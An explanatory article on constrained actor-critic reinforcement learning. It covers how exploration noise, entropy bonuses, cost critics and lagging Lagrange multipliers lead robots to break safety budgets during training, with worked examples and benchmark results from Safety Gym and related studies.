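# Exploration, safety violations and the cost critic in constrained actor-critic reinforcement learning

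## Actor-critic learning under a safety constraint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over time it learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which represents harm or risk, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. Actor-critic methods, one family of algorithms for such problems, divide the agent into an actor, which chooses actions, and one or more critics, which estimate how much reward or cost will follow from an action in the long run.

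Trial and error conflicts with safety limits because an agent that has to try an action to learn its effect will sometimes try a harmful one. In a simulator, this hurts nobody. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argued that simulators would be too crude for systems that deal with people, and that training, along with its mistakes, would therefore move into the real world.

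### A robot among hazard zones

Safety Gym, the set of simulated tasks that the three researchers released with their paper, includes a simple task that illustrates all the basic ideas. A small wheeled robot has to reach a goal, a circle on the floor, without entering hazard zones, which are also circles on the floor. Two of its wheels have separate motors and a rear wheel rolls freely, so the robot has to coordinate the two motors both to turn and to drive forward. The hazard zones are not physical obstacles, so the robot can drive through them, and when a zone lies between the robot and the goal, the shortest path goes through it.

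An episode is a sequence of many time steps. At each step the agent receives the state, s, which here consists of sensor readings of the robot's motion and simulated lidar readings that give the position of the goal and the hazards relative to the robot. The agent has no map. The action, a, is a pair of numbers between −1 and +1, one for each motor. The reward, r, is a small bonus for getting closer to the goal circle and a larger one for entering it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. The cost, c, is 1 on any step that the robot spends in a hazard zone and 0 otherwise. The layout changes at random with every episode, so memorising one route does not help. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to this benchmark, keeps the same robot and kind of hazard.

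The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. A good policy brings a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π.

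At every step, the agent can either exploit, by taking the greedy action (the best one according to its current estimates), or explore, by taking another action to learn more. Without exploration, the agent never discovers whether the actions it passes over are better than it estimates.

### How the critic and the actor learn

The critic is a function Q(s, a), usually a neural network, that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. One way to train it would be to wait for the end of each episode, add up the rewards and compare the total with the estimate. Such totals vary a great deal, since they depend on everything that happens later. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate after a single step instead. It uses the fact that the value of acting now should equal this step's reward plus the discounted value of the next step. If the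 robot takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in state s′, where its policy picks a′, then the temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the estimate moves by a fraction α of that error:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Suppose the critic's estimate is 5.0. The robot drives forward, earns 0.2 for progress, and the critic's estimate for the next step is 5.4. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.2 + 0.99 × 5.4 = 5.546, so the error is 0.546. With α = 0.1, the first estimate rises to about 5.05. Over many updates, high values spread backwards from the goal circle to the states that lead to it.

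With a neural network, the same idea becomes gradient descent on δ², averaged over a batch of recorded steps. Algorithms often compute the target with a separate, slowly changing copy of the network so that the target does not shift at every update. Either way, the target includes the estimate Q(s′, a′), so an error in that estimate passes into Q(s, a) and then into the estimates for earlier states.

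The actor has parameters of its own, θ, and turns a state into an action. It cannot compare all the possible motor commands, because there are infinitely many, so it uses the slope of the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) gives the rule for deep deterministic policy gradient, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, as an application of the chain rule:

∂Q/∂θ = ∂Q/∂a · ∂a/∂θ

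The term ∂Q/∂a is the change in estimated return if, for example, the left motor ran slightly faster, and ∂a/∂θ is the effect of the actor's parameters on that motor. Training averages the product over many states and adjusts θ to increase the estimated return. Actors that output probabilities rather than a single action use the policy gradient theorem. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) write this gradient in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* as the average of Q(s, a) times the gradient of the log-probability of the action. Both rules rely on the critic's estimates to improve the actor, so if the estimated return increases toward a hazard zone, training moves the actor toward it.

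An actor that outputs a single action doesn't explore on its own, so designers have to add exploration. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes gathering data with a noisy version of the actor, for example one that adds a random number from a normal distribution with variance 1 to each action. For a robot whose motor commands range only from −1 to +1, noise of that size would often be larger than the command itself. The noise also doesn't depend on where the hazards are.

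### The cost budget and the second critic

Nothing so far keeps the robot out of the hazard zones. The simplest remedy would be to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, but Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the agent from learning anything. They also object that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't guarantee safety during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. OpenAI proposes choosing an acceptable collision rate instead, and adjusting the fine until the car meets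 it.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, expresses this formally. Let J_C(π) be the expected cumulative cost of policy π, and let d be the cost budget. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) set d = 10 per episode for their navigation tasks, so the robot may spend an average of ten steps per episode inside hazard zones. Theoretical work often discounts costs in the same way as rewards, whereas Ray and colleagues add up the costs of an episode without discounting them. The same value of d can therefore be strict in one study and lenient in another.

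The budget limits the average cost per episode, so a policy can meet it and still have some very unsafe episodes. For example, nine episodes with no cost and one with 100 unsafe steps exactly meet a budget of ten. If such an episode is unacceptable, designers can constrain the probability of exceeding a given cost, or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a given fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Ray and colleagues list both as extensions of the CMDP, along with separate limits for each state.

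A CMDP also takes the cost function as given. Critics object that a badly designed cost function still produces an unsafe agent, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues answer that developers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with reward functions. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" carries over from one task to another more easily than a reward does.

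Where it is possible to list every state and action, linear programming solves a CMDP, as Yu and colleagues note. Lidar readings and continuous motor commands allow no such list, and most actor-critic methods turn the constraint into a price. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on cost, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the resulting problem as

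min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The algorithm raises λ when cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when cost stays below.

To act on this price, the agent needs a forecast of cost as well as of reward, and so it has two critics. The reward critic Q_R learns from r as described above. The cost critic Q_C, which many papers call a safety critic, learns by the same update with c in place of r:

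δ_C = c + γQ_C(s′, a′) − Q_C(s, a)

In some methods it estimates the probability of failure rather than a sum of costs. The actor then maximises

Q_R(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a).

The budget d drops out here because λd is the same for every action, but d still governs behaviour through its effect on λ.

For example, the robot may face a hazard zone with the goal behind it. Driving straight through has an expected return of 8 and an expected cost of 6, while going round has a return of 7 and a cost of 1. At λ = 0.1 the straight route scores 7.4 and the detour 6.9, so the actor learns to drive through. At λ = 0.5 the scores are 5.0 and 6.5, so it learns to go round. The preference changes at λ = 0.2. If the cost critic wrongly estimates the cost of the straight route at 2 instead of 6, that route scores 7.0 at λ = 0.5, and the actor drives through the hazard when it should go round. If the critic instead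 overestimated the cost of a clear gap between two hazard zones, the robot could take an unnecessary detour.

### Training cost and test cost

Ray and colleagues point out that the CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but gives no method for staying within the budget while the agent is still looking for an acceptable policy. How serious this gap is depends partly on where the agent's data come from.

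An on-policy method learns only from data that the current policy has just gathered, and discards the data after the update. An off-policy method stores its experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from steps that older or noisier policies took. Reusing data means the robot needs fewer steps in the world, which matters if each step carries some risk. Li and colleagues nevertheless found that most safe reinforcement learning methods were on-policy. Their explanation is that each update can enforce the constraint directly when the policy being trained also gathers the data.

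Training cost is the cost the agent incurs while collecting data, and test cost is the cost of the learned policy when researchers evaluate it. The two are identical in the on-policy experiments of Li and colleagues. They can differ in off-policy learning, because the exploring policy that controls the robot during training is not the one researchers test afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) therefore measures the return and cost of the data-gathering policy separately from those of the target policy.

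Li and colleagues add that on-policy methods "naturally" satisfy the budget in both phases. This claim is too strong, because training and test costs can be equal and both be too high, and their own driving experiment contains an example. They trained several agents for 512,000 steps in simulated traffic under a limit close to zero, then tested each for 2,000 episodes. At a T-junction, the on-policy agent had 5,513 collisions and departures from the road during training and 286 in the test. CAL, an off-policy method with a deliberately cautious cost critic, had 1,675 in training and 36 in the test. ORAC, an off-policy method that seeks out promising actions, had 3,837 and 33. The two off-policy agents were nearly level in the test, but ORAC had more than twice as many accidents as CAL in training, a difference that test costs alone would not show. Each figure comes from a single training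 run, so the exact ratios are weak evidence.

Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs over the whole of training divided by the total number of steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of ten per episode, the average training episode meets the budget if the cost rate is at most 0.01. They concede that a run that swings between very safe and very dangerous phases can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

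### Why the problem is hard

Exploration can violate the safety limit. Even if a robot has a sound policy, adding noise to its motor commands may push it into a hazard zone that the policy passes close to. At the start of training, the robot doesn't yet have a sound policy. OpenAI's announcement describes a factory robot arm that begins by flailing at random while people work nearby.

The cost critic learns about danger only from the data. Most steps in the navigation task incur no cost, so a critic with little experience has few examples of harm to learn from. Li and colleagues observed that in these tasks the critic underestimated cost early in training, and that the agents exceeded their budget during the same period, in both training and tests. They also acknowledge that their own method for limiting exploration does not control cost effectively while the critic's estimates are unreliable.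 The robot has to incur the cost of a zone to learn that it is costly, unless someone supplies that knowledge in another form.

Avoiding exploration does not solve the problem, because a greedy agent can keep following a poor policy indefinitely. Suppose the robot has learned to circle a cluster of hazards, although a safe gap runs through the middle. If its estimates rank the detour highest, it takes the detour every time and gathers no data about the gap that could correct them. If small changes to the route make things worse by taking the robot into the outer hazard zones, the detour is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it even though a better policy exists. According to Yu and colleagues, existing results for the Lagrangian approach guarantee only that training reaches a point where the gradient is zero, so they do not rule out ending at a local optimum.

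These difficulties also make one another worse. Less exploration lowers training cost, but it gives the cost critic less data and makes the robot less likely to find the gap. A bias towards high cost estimates protects against unknown hazards, but it also makes every unknown gap look like a hazard.

Researchers have responded in four ways. Some require only the final policy to be safe and accept violations during training, at least in a simulator. Others argue that the cost critic should be pessimistic, with estimates biased upwards wherever data are scarce. Advocates of optimistic exploration want the agent to try actions that might turn out well, but only as far as the cost budget allows. A fourth group would use a separate safety filter, which blocks or replaces dangerous actions before the robot carries them out, rather than rely on a learned critic for safety.

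## How exploration carries an agent past a safety margin

A robot can exceed its cost budget even when its cost critic is right about everything that has happened so far. Random variation in its actions can push it over a limit that its average action would stay within. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, rewards the robot for keeping that variation large. The robot can also enter a situation for which it has no data. It may also collect data with one policy while learning another, in which case the cost estimates describe a policy it isn't following. The Lagrange multiplier also reacts late, since it rises only after cost has exceeded the budget.

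### Noise and the safety margin

Suppose that a robot's reward at each step equals its speed, and that every step above a speed of 1.0 incurs a cost of 1. The robot draws its speed at each step from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its cost critic gives the correct cost for every speed. The probability of breaking the limit on any one step is

1 − Φ((1.0 − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

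With σ = 0.2, a mean of 0.9 is half a standard deviation below the limit, so the robot breaks the limit on 31% of steps even though its average speed is within it. To reduce that to 2.5%, the mean has to be 1.96 standard deviations below the limit, at 1.0 − 1.96 × 0.2, or about 0.61. With σ = 0.05, a mean of about 0.90 gives the same 2.5% rate, so the robot with wider noise gets about a third less reward. For a fixed violation rate, the safety margin has to grow in proportion to σ, and in this task the reward falls by the full margin.

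A real robot has inertia, so rapid changes in its motor commands partly cancel out before they affect its speed, but they still strain the hardware. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a small four-legged robot, Minitaur, with soft actor-critic. They damped variation in its commands faster than about five cycles per second to protect the motors from "jerky random exploration". Slower variation passes through such a filter and can still tip the robot over.

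### The entropy bonus in soft actor-critic

Noise would do less harm if it faded as the robot learned, but soft actor-critic gives the actor a reason to keep it. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) adds a term for randomness to the usual objective, which becomes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ].

H is the entropy of the policy, the average of −log π(a|s), and it increases as the policy spreads its choices more widely. The temperature α sets how much entropy is worth in units of reward, and as α approaches zero, the objective reduces to the ordinary one. The entropy term is meant to make the agent explore widely while giving up on clearly unpromising actions. For a single normally distributed action, H equals ln σ plus a constant, so doubling σ, the width of the noise, adds 0.69α to the objective at every step.

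*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) replaces J_R with this objective in the Lagrangian problem, so the actor is trained with an entropy bonus that pushes σ up and a cost penalty that pushes it down. For the speed-limit robot with a mean of 0.9 and α = 0.4, widening σ from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the bonus by 0.4 × ln 4, or 0.55 per step. It also raises the share of unsafe steps from 2.3% to 31%, which adds 0.29λ to the penalty. The added bonus therefore exceeds the added penalty as long as λ is below about 1.9, and λ often starts at or near zero.

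Suppose now that λ has settled at a value that holds violations to 2.5% of steps. The mean must then equal 1 − 1.96σ, and the objective per step, apart from a constant, is

1 − 1.96σ + α ln σ.

This is largest at σ = α/1.96. With α = 0.1, the best σ is about 0.05 and the mean speed is about 0.90. With α = 0.4, they are about 0.20 and 0.60. The randomness lowers the robot's mean speed by exactly α. So the bonus causes violations while λ is too low, and reduces reward once λ is high enough.

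Many implementations adjust α until entropy meets a target, commonly −1 for each dimension of the action. The target is meant to be a minimum, but *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) found that average entropy stayed at the target in the standard algorithm. For one normally distributed action, an entropy of −1 means σ ≈ 0.09, and the speed-limit robot could then average no more than 0.83 at the 2.5% violation rate. Because the target applies to an average, an actor can in principle act precisely in dangerous states and more randomly in harmless ones. The speed-limit robot has no harmless states, since it gets the most reward by driving near the limit all the time.

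Ha and colleagues used one multiplier for the entropy target and another for a safety constraint, which limited the tilt of Minitaur's body to 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways. In simulation, the constrained agent fell about 40 times before it learned to walk, compared with over 100 times for soft actor-critic without a safety term. The best fixed penalty led to even fewer falls, but finding it takes repeated training runs, which would be impractical on a physical robot.

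### States with no record of harm

Even without action noise, an agent can enter a dangerous state it has never encountered. Suppose the wheeled robot has driven 10,000 steps without entering a hazard zone. The cost was 0 at every step, so a cost critic that outputs zero everywhere fits the data perfectly. Raising the multiplier λ doesn't help, because λ times zero is still zero. If the reward critic assigns a high value to the straight path through a zone to the goal, the actor will take that path. Temporal-difference updates can raise the predicted cost of the states that lead into a zone only after the robot has entered one.

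A neural network can extend that warning to other zones that look similar on the lidar, but its training helps much less with a new kind of hazard, such as a moving obstacle. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object more generally that learned safety critics guarantee nothing in states absent from their training data. They also observe that methods with little prior knowledge of the robot violate their constraints most at the start, when the untrained policy acts at random.

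Off-policy methods often begin with a period of random actions to fill the replay buffer. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, used 5,000 such steps in small tasks and 50,000 in larger ones. Published violation counts don't always include this phase. Li and colleagues' count of training accidents in simulated traffic, for example, excludes the first 5,120 steps.

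Some unsafe steps teach the agent more than others. Eckel and colleagues compare two paths with similar total costs, one that stays inside a forbidden region for eight consecutive steps and one that crosses its edge repeatedly, for at most three steps at a time. They argue that the second path is both less harmful and more informative, because it shows the critic where the boundary lies. This is plausible if the agent can leave the region again, but it doesn't help when the first crossing is fatal. Theorists have proved that in some problems an agent cannot resolve its uncertainty without risking a fatal crossing.

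### Collecting data with a different policy

In off-policy learning, the cost critic's target uses the next action that the learned policy would take. The critic therefore estimates the learned policy's cost, and the budget applies to that estimate. If a different policy controls the agent during training, the agent can exceed its budget even when every estimate is correct.

The gap can be large in deep deterministic policy gradient, which adds noise to an actor that outputs a single action. In the speed-limit task, an exact cost critic assigns zero cost to speeds of both 0.9 and 1.0, because the policy without noise never breaks the limit at either speed. Training therefore moves the actor right up to the limit of 1.0. With noise of σ = 0.2, half of all training steps then break the limit, but a test without noise records no violations.

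Soft actor-critic avoids this gap because its critic accounts for the actor's randomness. Some methods built on it reopen the gap by shifting the average action during data collection towards actions that might bring more reward. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, the shift does not depend on cost. For a single action, it is √(2δ) standard deviations, where δ caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the exploring distribution differs from the learned one. If the learned policy has a mean speed of 0.61 with σ = 0.2, and δ = 0.5, the exploring policy has a mean of 0.81 and breaks the limit on 17% of steps, compared with 2.5% for the learned policy.

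The T-junction results of Li and colleagues fit this pattern. The optimistic ORAC had far more accidents than the cautious CAL in training but not in tests. At an intersection without traffic lights, the difference in training was even wider, with 3,589 accidents for ORAC and 739 for CAL, although ORAC again did slightly better in the test. The two agents also use different cost critics, so exploration may not explain the whole difference.

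Eckel and colleagues looked for the same pattern over the course of training. For each batch, they measured the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, as a share of episode length, and averaged the worst tenth of these values. In the hardest version of Circle2D, a small navigation task they designed, the off-policy agent SAC-LB scored 0.45 in the first third of training and 0.56 in the last. In its worst episodes, it was still spending more than half the episode, on average, inside the forbidden region without a break, although its final policy incurred no cost in tests. The score of the on-policy agent TRPO-Lag fell from 0.42 to 0.19.

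They conclude that on-policy agents do their most dangerous exploring early, while off-policy agents keep returning to unsafe regions. The claim about on-policy agents is weaker than it looks. TRPO-Lag had learned to drive straight through the forbidden region, which took about nine steps of a 50-step episode. Its test cost was 9.0 against a limit of 5, and its cost rate over the whole of training was 0.21, nearly double SAC-LB's 0.11. In the easiest version of the task, the on-policy scores didn't fall. The results show that an agent can test safely after long violations during training, though the averages cover only three runs.

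### Errors that the agent cannot undo

A robot that briefly exceeds its speed limit can slow down at the next step, but after a collision it may not get another step. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based game tasks, includes both cases. Under its soft constraint, an agent that steps on lava loses some health and continues, while under the hard constraint any contact with lava ends the episode.

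How much noise an agent can use depends on whether its errors are recoverable. If they are, a budget limits their average number. If a single error is unacceptable, the agent has to limit the probability of any error, which over n steps with independent noise is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability per step. At p = 2.5%, an episode of 1,000 steps has 25 violations on average and is practically certain to have at least one. The table gives the highest mean speed that meets each of three requirements in the speed-limit task. Li and colleagues use the middle one, an average of five violations per 1,000 steps, for simulated robots with a speed limit.

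| Requirement over 1,000 steps | Violation rate per step | Mean speed, σ = 0.2 | Mean speed, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 violations on average | 2.5% | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 5 violations on average | 0.5% | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 1% chance of any violation | 0.001% | 0.15 | 0.79 |

If breaking the limit meant a crash, the robot with wide noise would have to travel at 0.15, close to a standstill. Narrower noise would let it go five times as fast.

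*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the related argument that the entropy bonus makes it hard for soft actor-critic to learn workable control in tasks such as flying a quadcopter. These tasks require precise actions at a series of critical states, where a randomised policy can lead to unrecoverable failures. The argument concerns lost return rather than a separate safety cost, but a crash would count against the policy on either measure.

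Simulators hide this difference because a reset makes every error recoverable. *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues, 2025) warns, however, of irreversible damage on real systems. Even harmless falls take up time on a physical robot. Minitaur needed more than 12 seconds to get up and reset, which is longer than a training episode.

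### Violations on physical robots

In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) counted safety violations while a two-armed mobile robot called Tiago learned four household tasks. Each method had 50 minutes of real-world training per task, followed by ten test attempts. The task rewards penalised collisions and large contact forces, so these are presumably the violations they counted.

| Method | Wiping a board | Wiping past an obstacle | Rubbish to tray | Rubbish to bag | Total violations | Successes in 40 tests |
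|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | 8 | 22 | 6 | 9 | 45 | 0 |
| RLPD | 34 | 37 | 26 | 33 | 130 | 9 |
| SLAC | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 33 |

SERL, a form of soft actor-critic, learned from scratch. It averaged a violation every four and a half minutes and never completed a task in the tests. RLPD started with data from a simulation of the same task and had nearly three times as many violations. This may be because a partly competent robot reaches the board or table more often and so has more chances to hit it.

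Hu and colleagues' method, SLAC, first learns a set of five-second behaviours in a crude simulator, with penalties for collisions, large forces and abrupt movements. On the real robot it still receives an entropy bonus, but the randomness affects which behaviour it chooses rather than each motor command. Its low violation count fits the view that unstructured action noise causes many violations. The comparison cannot isolate that cause, because SLAC also changes how the critic learns and how often the agent decides.

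Legged robots provide a second case. Yang and colleagues report fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of training on a physical quadruped, with a recovery controller that took over whenever the robot came close to falling. Such a low count can leave out earlier falls if the recovery controller itself learned by trial and error. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that its two recovery controllers for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, fell 586 and 1,027 times while they learned. Developers can train recovery controllers in a simulator or a protective rig, where falls do little harm.

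## The view that only the final policy must be safe

A fall in a simulator damages nothing, whether a recovery controller or the whole agent is learning from it. It may therefore be enough to apply the safety limit to the deployed policy and to treat violations during training as nothing worse than lost computing time. Ray and colleagues want training to be safe as well, but they concede that dangerous exploration is usually no concern if it all happens in a simulator.

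### The case for accepting training violations

The definition of a CMDP supports this view because its condition, J_C(π) ≤ d, applies to a single policy, however many unsafe policies the agent used during training. After training, developers can also run the finished policy for thousands of simulated episodes and reject it if its average cost is above the budget. They can't test a policy this thoroughly while it is still changing.

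Violations also provide the cost critic's examples of harm, so forbidding them in a simulator would remove this training data without protecting anyone. Developers who accept violations can also let the agent explore more widely.

Ray and colleagues argue that a safe policy needs to meet a cost budget rather than have the lowest possible cost, because safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further makes a system no safer in any useful sense. Once the agent reaches that point, it can concentrate on reward.

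### How primal-dual learning works

The usual way to find such a policy is primal-dual learning, which adjusts the policy's parameters (the primal variables) and the Lagrange multiplier (the dual variable) in turn. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm averages their costs to estimate J_C.
2. The algorithm updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).
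3. The critics learn from the new data.
4. The actor changes its policy to increase Q_R − λQ_C.

The learning rate η determines how fast λ changes. With a budget of 25, an average cost of 65 and η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.4 in one round. The maximum in step 2 keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for causing harm. λ stops changing only when cost equals the budget, or when λ is zero and cost is below the budget. So if training settles, it settles on a policy that meets the constraint.

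Step 2 uses measured costs rather than the critic's estimates. If the critic underestimates cost, λ keeps rising until the measured average meets the budget, which can partly make up for the error. However, training may not settle. Yu and colleagues point out that every value of λ defines a new reinforcement learning problem, and that alternating small updates to the policy and the multiplier can be unstable.

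Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that a version of this method converges. Their algorithm replaces the reward with r − λc and trains a single critic on the result. The critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly and the multiplier λ slowest, so the critic and actor can nearly settle before λ changes much. Under further technical conditions, training then converges with probability one to a policy within the budget. The proof assumes that an agent trained only to reduce its discounted cost could never get stuck at a policy above the budget. This is plausible for a limit on motor torque, because a robot that applies no torque meets the limit. The theorem does not cover the policies before convergence or guarantee that the final policy earns the most reward possible.

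Tessler and colleagues tested the algorithm on six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average torque. No single fixed penalty suited all six. A penalty of 0.1 worked for the four-legged Ant, but it left the Humanoid above the limit at 28.5% and reduced the reward of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, to about zero. With the adaptive multiplier, HalfCheetah earned 1,547 but slightly exceeded the limit at 26.7%. The Walker2d robot used 24.6% torque and earned 3,364 without any penalty, but with the adaptive method it used 25.2% and earned only 592. The algorithm can therefore converge to a policy near the limit that earns far less reward than another policy that meets the limit.

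### Why the multiplier lags behind cost

Apart from the floor at zero, λ equals η times the sum of all past differences between cost and budget, so it reflects the history of violations rather than the current cost. Suppose a robot's average cost changes by 10(1 − λ) per round, rising while λ is below 1 and falling while λ is above 1. The budget is 25, cost starts at 5, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.02.

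λ stays at zero until cost exceeds 25. Cost then climbs to 47 before λ reaches 1 and stops the rise. Because cost is still far above the budget, λ continues to increase, and by the time cost has fallen back to 25, λ is about 2, twice the value it needs. The robot becomes far too cautious and its cost drops below 3. λ then falls to zero, and the cycle begins again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The standard update is integral control, which responds to accumulated error, and a badly tuned integral controller typically lags by a quarter of a cycle. They added two terms:

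λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,previous))

Here I is the accumulated excess, which cannot fall below zero. The proportional term, with weight K_P, depends on the current excess and falls to zero as soon as cost returns to the budget. The derivative term, with weight K_D, raises λ while cost is rising, even before cost reaches the budget. The table below applies each rule to the example.

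| Rule for λ | Highest cost | Lowest cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Integral only (K_I = 0.02) | 47 | 3 |
| With proportional term (K_P = 0.05) | 38 | 24 |
| With both terms (K_D = 0.05) | 35 | 24 |

The extra terms remove the oscillation but not the first violation. Once cost is steady at the budget, both terms are zero, so the integral term alone has to hold λ at 1. That requires an accumulated excess of 1/0.02, or 50, over successive rounds. An agent that starts with λ = 0 therefore has to exceed its budget before λ can settle at 1.

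Starting with a high λ avoids this but can reduce reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, started λ at 1,000 in two simple tasks. The agents met their constraint, but their returns could be substantially lower. A high starting value also doesn't help once λ has come down. In another task, a simulated ant met its constraint until it learned to run at around iteration 350, and its cost then rose faster than λ could adjust.

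With integral control alone, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the Safety Gym tasks. Adding a proportional term eliminated the oscillation for a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, at cost limits from 50 to 200. Raising the integral gain K_I also suppressed the oscillation, but λ then swung between extremes and the return fell. For the same total excess cost, proportional and integral control together reached higher returns than integral control alone.

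*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID method and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning, so the PID method's advantage may depend on the task and the settings. Convergence proofs such as that of Tessler and colleagues require λ to change slowly, but Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may then pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

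### Limiting the violation at every update

Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, has no lag because it computes a new multiplier from scratch at every update. It considers only policies close to the current one, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most δ. Among these, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget. The estimates use states that the current policy visited, so they become less accurate as the new policy moves away from it. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting error:

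J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one.

The bound is loose in practice. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows a cost of d + 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. It also applies to the exact update, while the working algorithm uses approximations and noisy samples. When no nearby policy appears to meet the budget, CPO makes a recovery update aimed only at reducing cost.

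In the original experiments, CPO kept cost close to the limit throughout training, while a primal-dual agent had spikes in cost. Achiam and colleagues also gave most of their CPO agents a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. The margin almost completely offset the approximation errors.

Later methods still control each update but simplify the calculation. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) uses only first-order gradients and still provides an approximate bound on the worst violation during training. *CSPO* (2026) returns to the budget gradually, because doing so in a single update can be too aggressive when gradients are noisy. Each update aims to reduce the excess to a fraction σ of its current value. With σ = 0.5, an excess of 40 would ideally shrink to 20, then 10, then 5.

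### Safety Gym and its successors

Safety Gym provided the first large comparison of these methods, in 2019. Its 18 constrained tasks combined three robots (a simple point robot, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo), three jobs (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. The obstacles included hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The budget was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

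Ray and colleagues compared CPO with PPO and TRPO, two standard on-policy algorithms that ignore cost, and with Lagrangian versions of both. The table shows averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO's results equal 1. Excess cost is how far the final policy's cost exceeded the budget.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
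| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned more reward than the Lagrangian agents but still had 59% of PPO's excess cost. The Lagrangian agents nearly met the budget and also had a lower cost rate during training, despite the lag in λ. OpenAI described this as "overturning a previous result in the field". The reversal has limits because Ray and colleagues left out CPO's safety margin, tuned the algorithms by hand and ran each only three times per task. Their Lagrangian agents also performed very poorly on Doggo, where PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of zero.

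Eckel and colleagues later found more mixed results, with neither family of methods reliably safer. With a cost budget of 25, CPO had a test cost of 13 in a circle-running task, compared with 75 for TRPO-Lagrangian. In a goal-reaching task, CPO had the higher cost, at 43 compared with 27.

Two benchmarks from 2023 have replaced Safety Gym. Safety-Gymnasium extends it with more robots, tasks and algorithms. *GUARD* also builds on Safety Gym and, according to Eckel and colleagues, tests TRPO-based methods on a broad set of robots and tasks.

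### What an average hides

A final policy that meets its budget on average may still exceed it in many individual episodes. If the speed-limit robot breaks the limit on 2.5% of 1,000 independent steps, it averages exactly 25 violations per episode, but about 45% of its episodes have more. For only 1% of episodes to exceed 25, the average would have to be between 15 and 16. The robot with wide noise can achieve this by reducing its mean speed slightly, from 0.61 to about 0.57.

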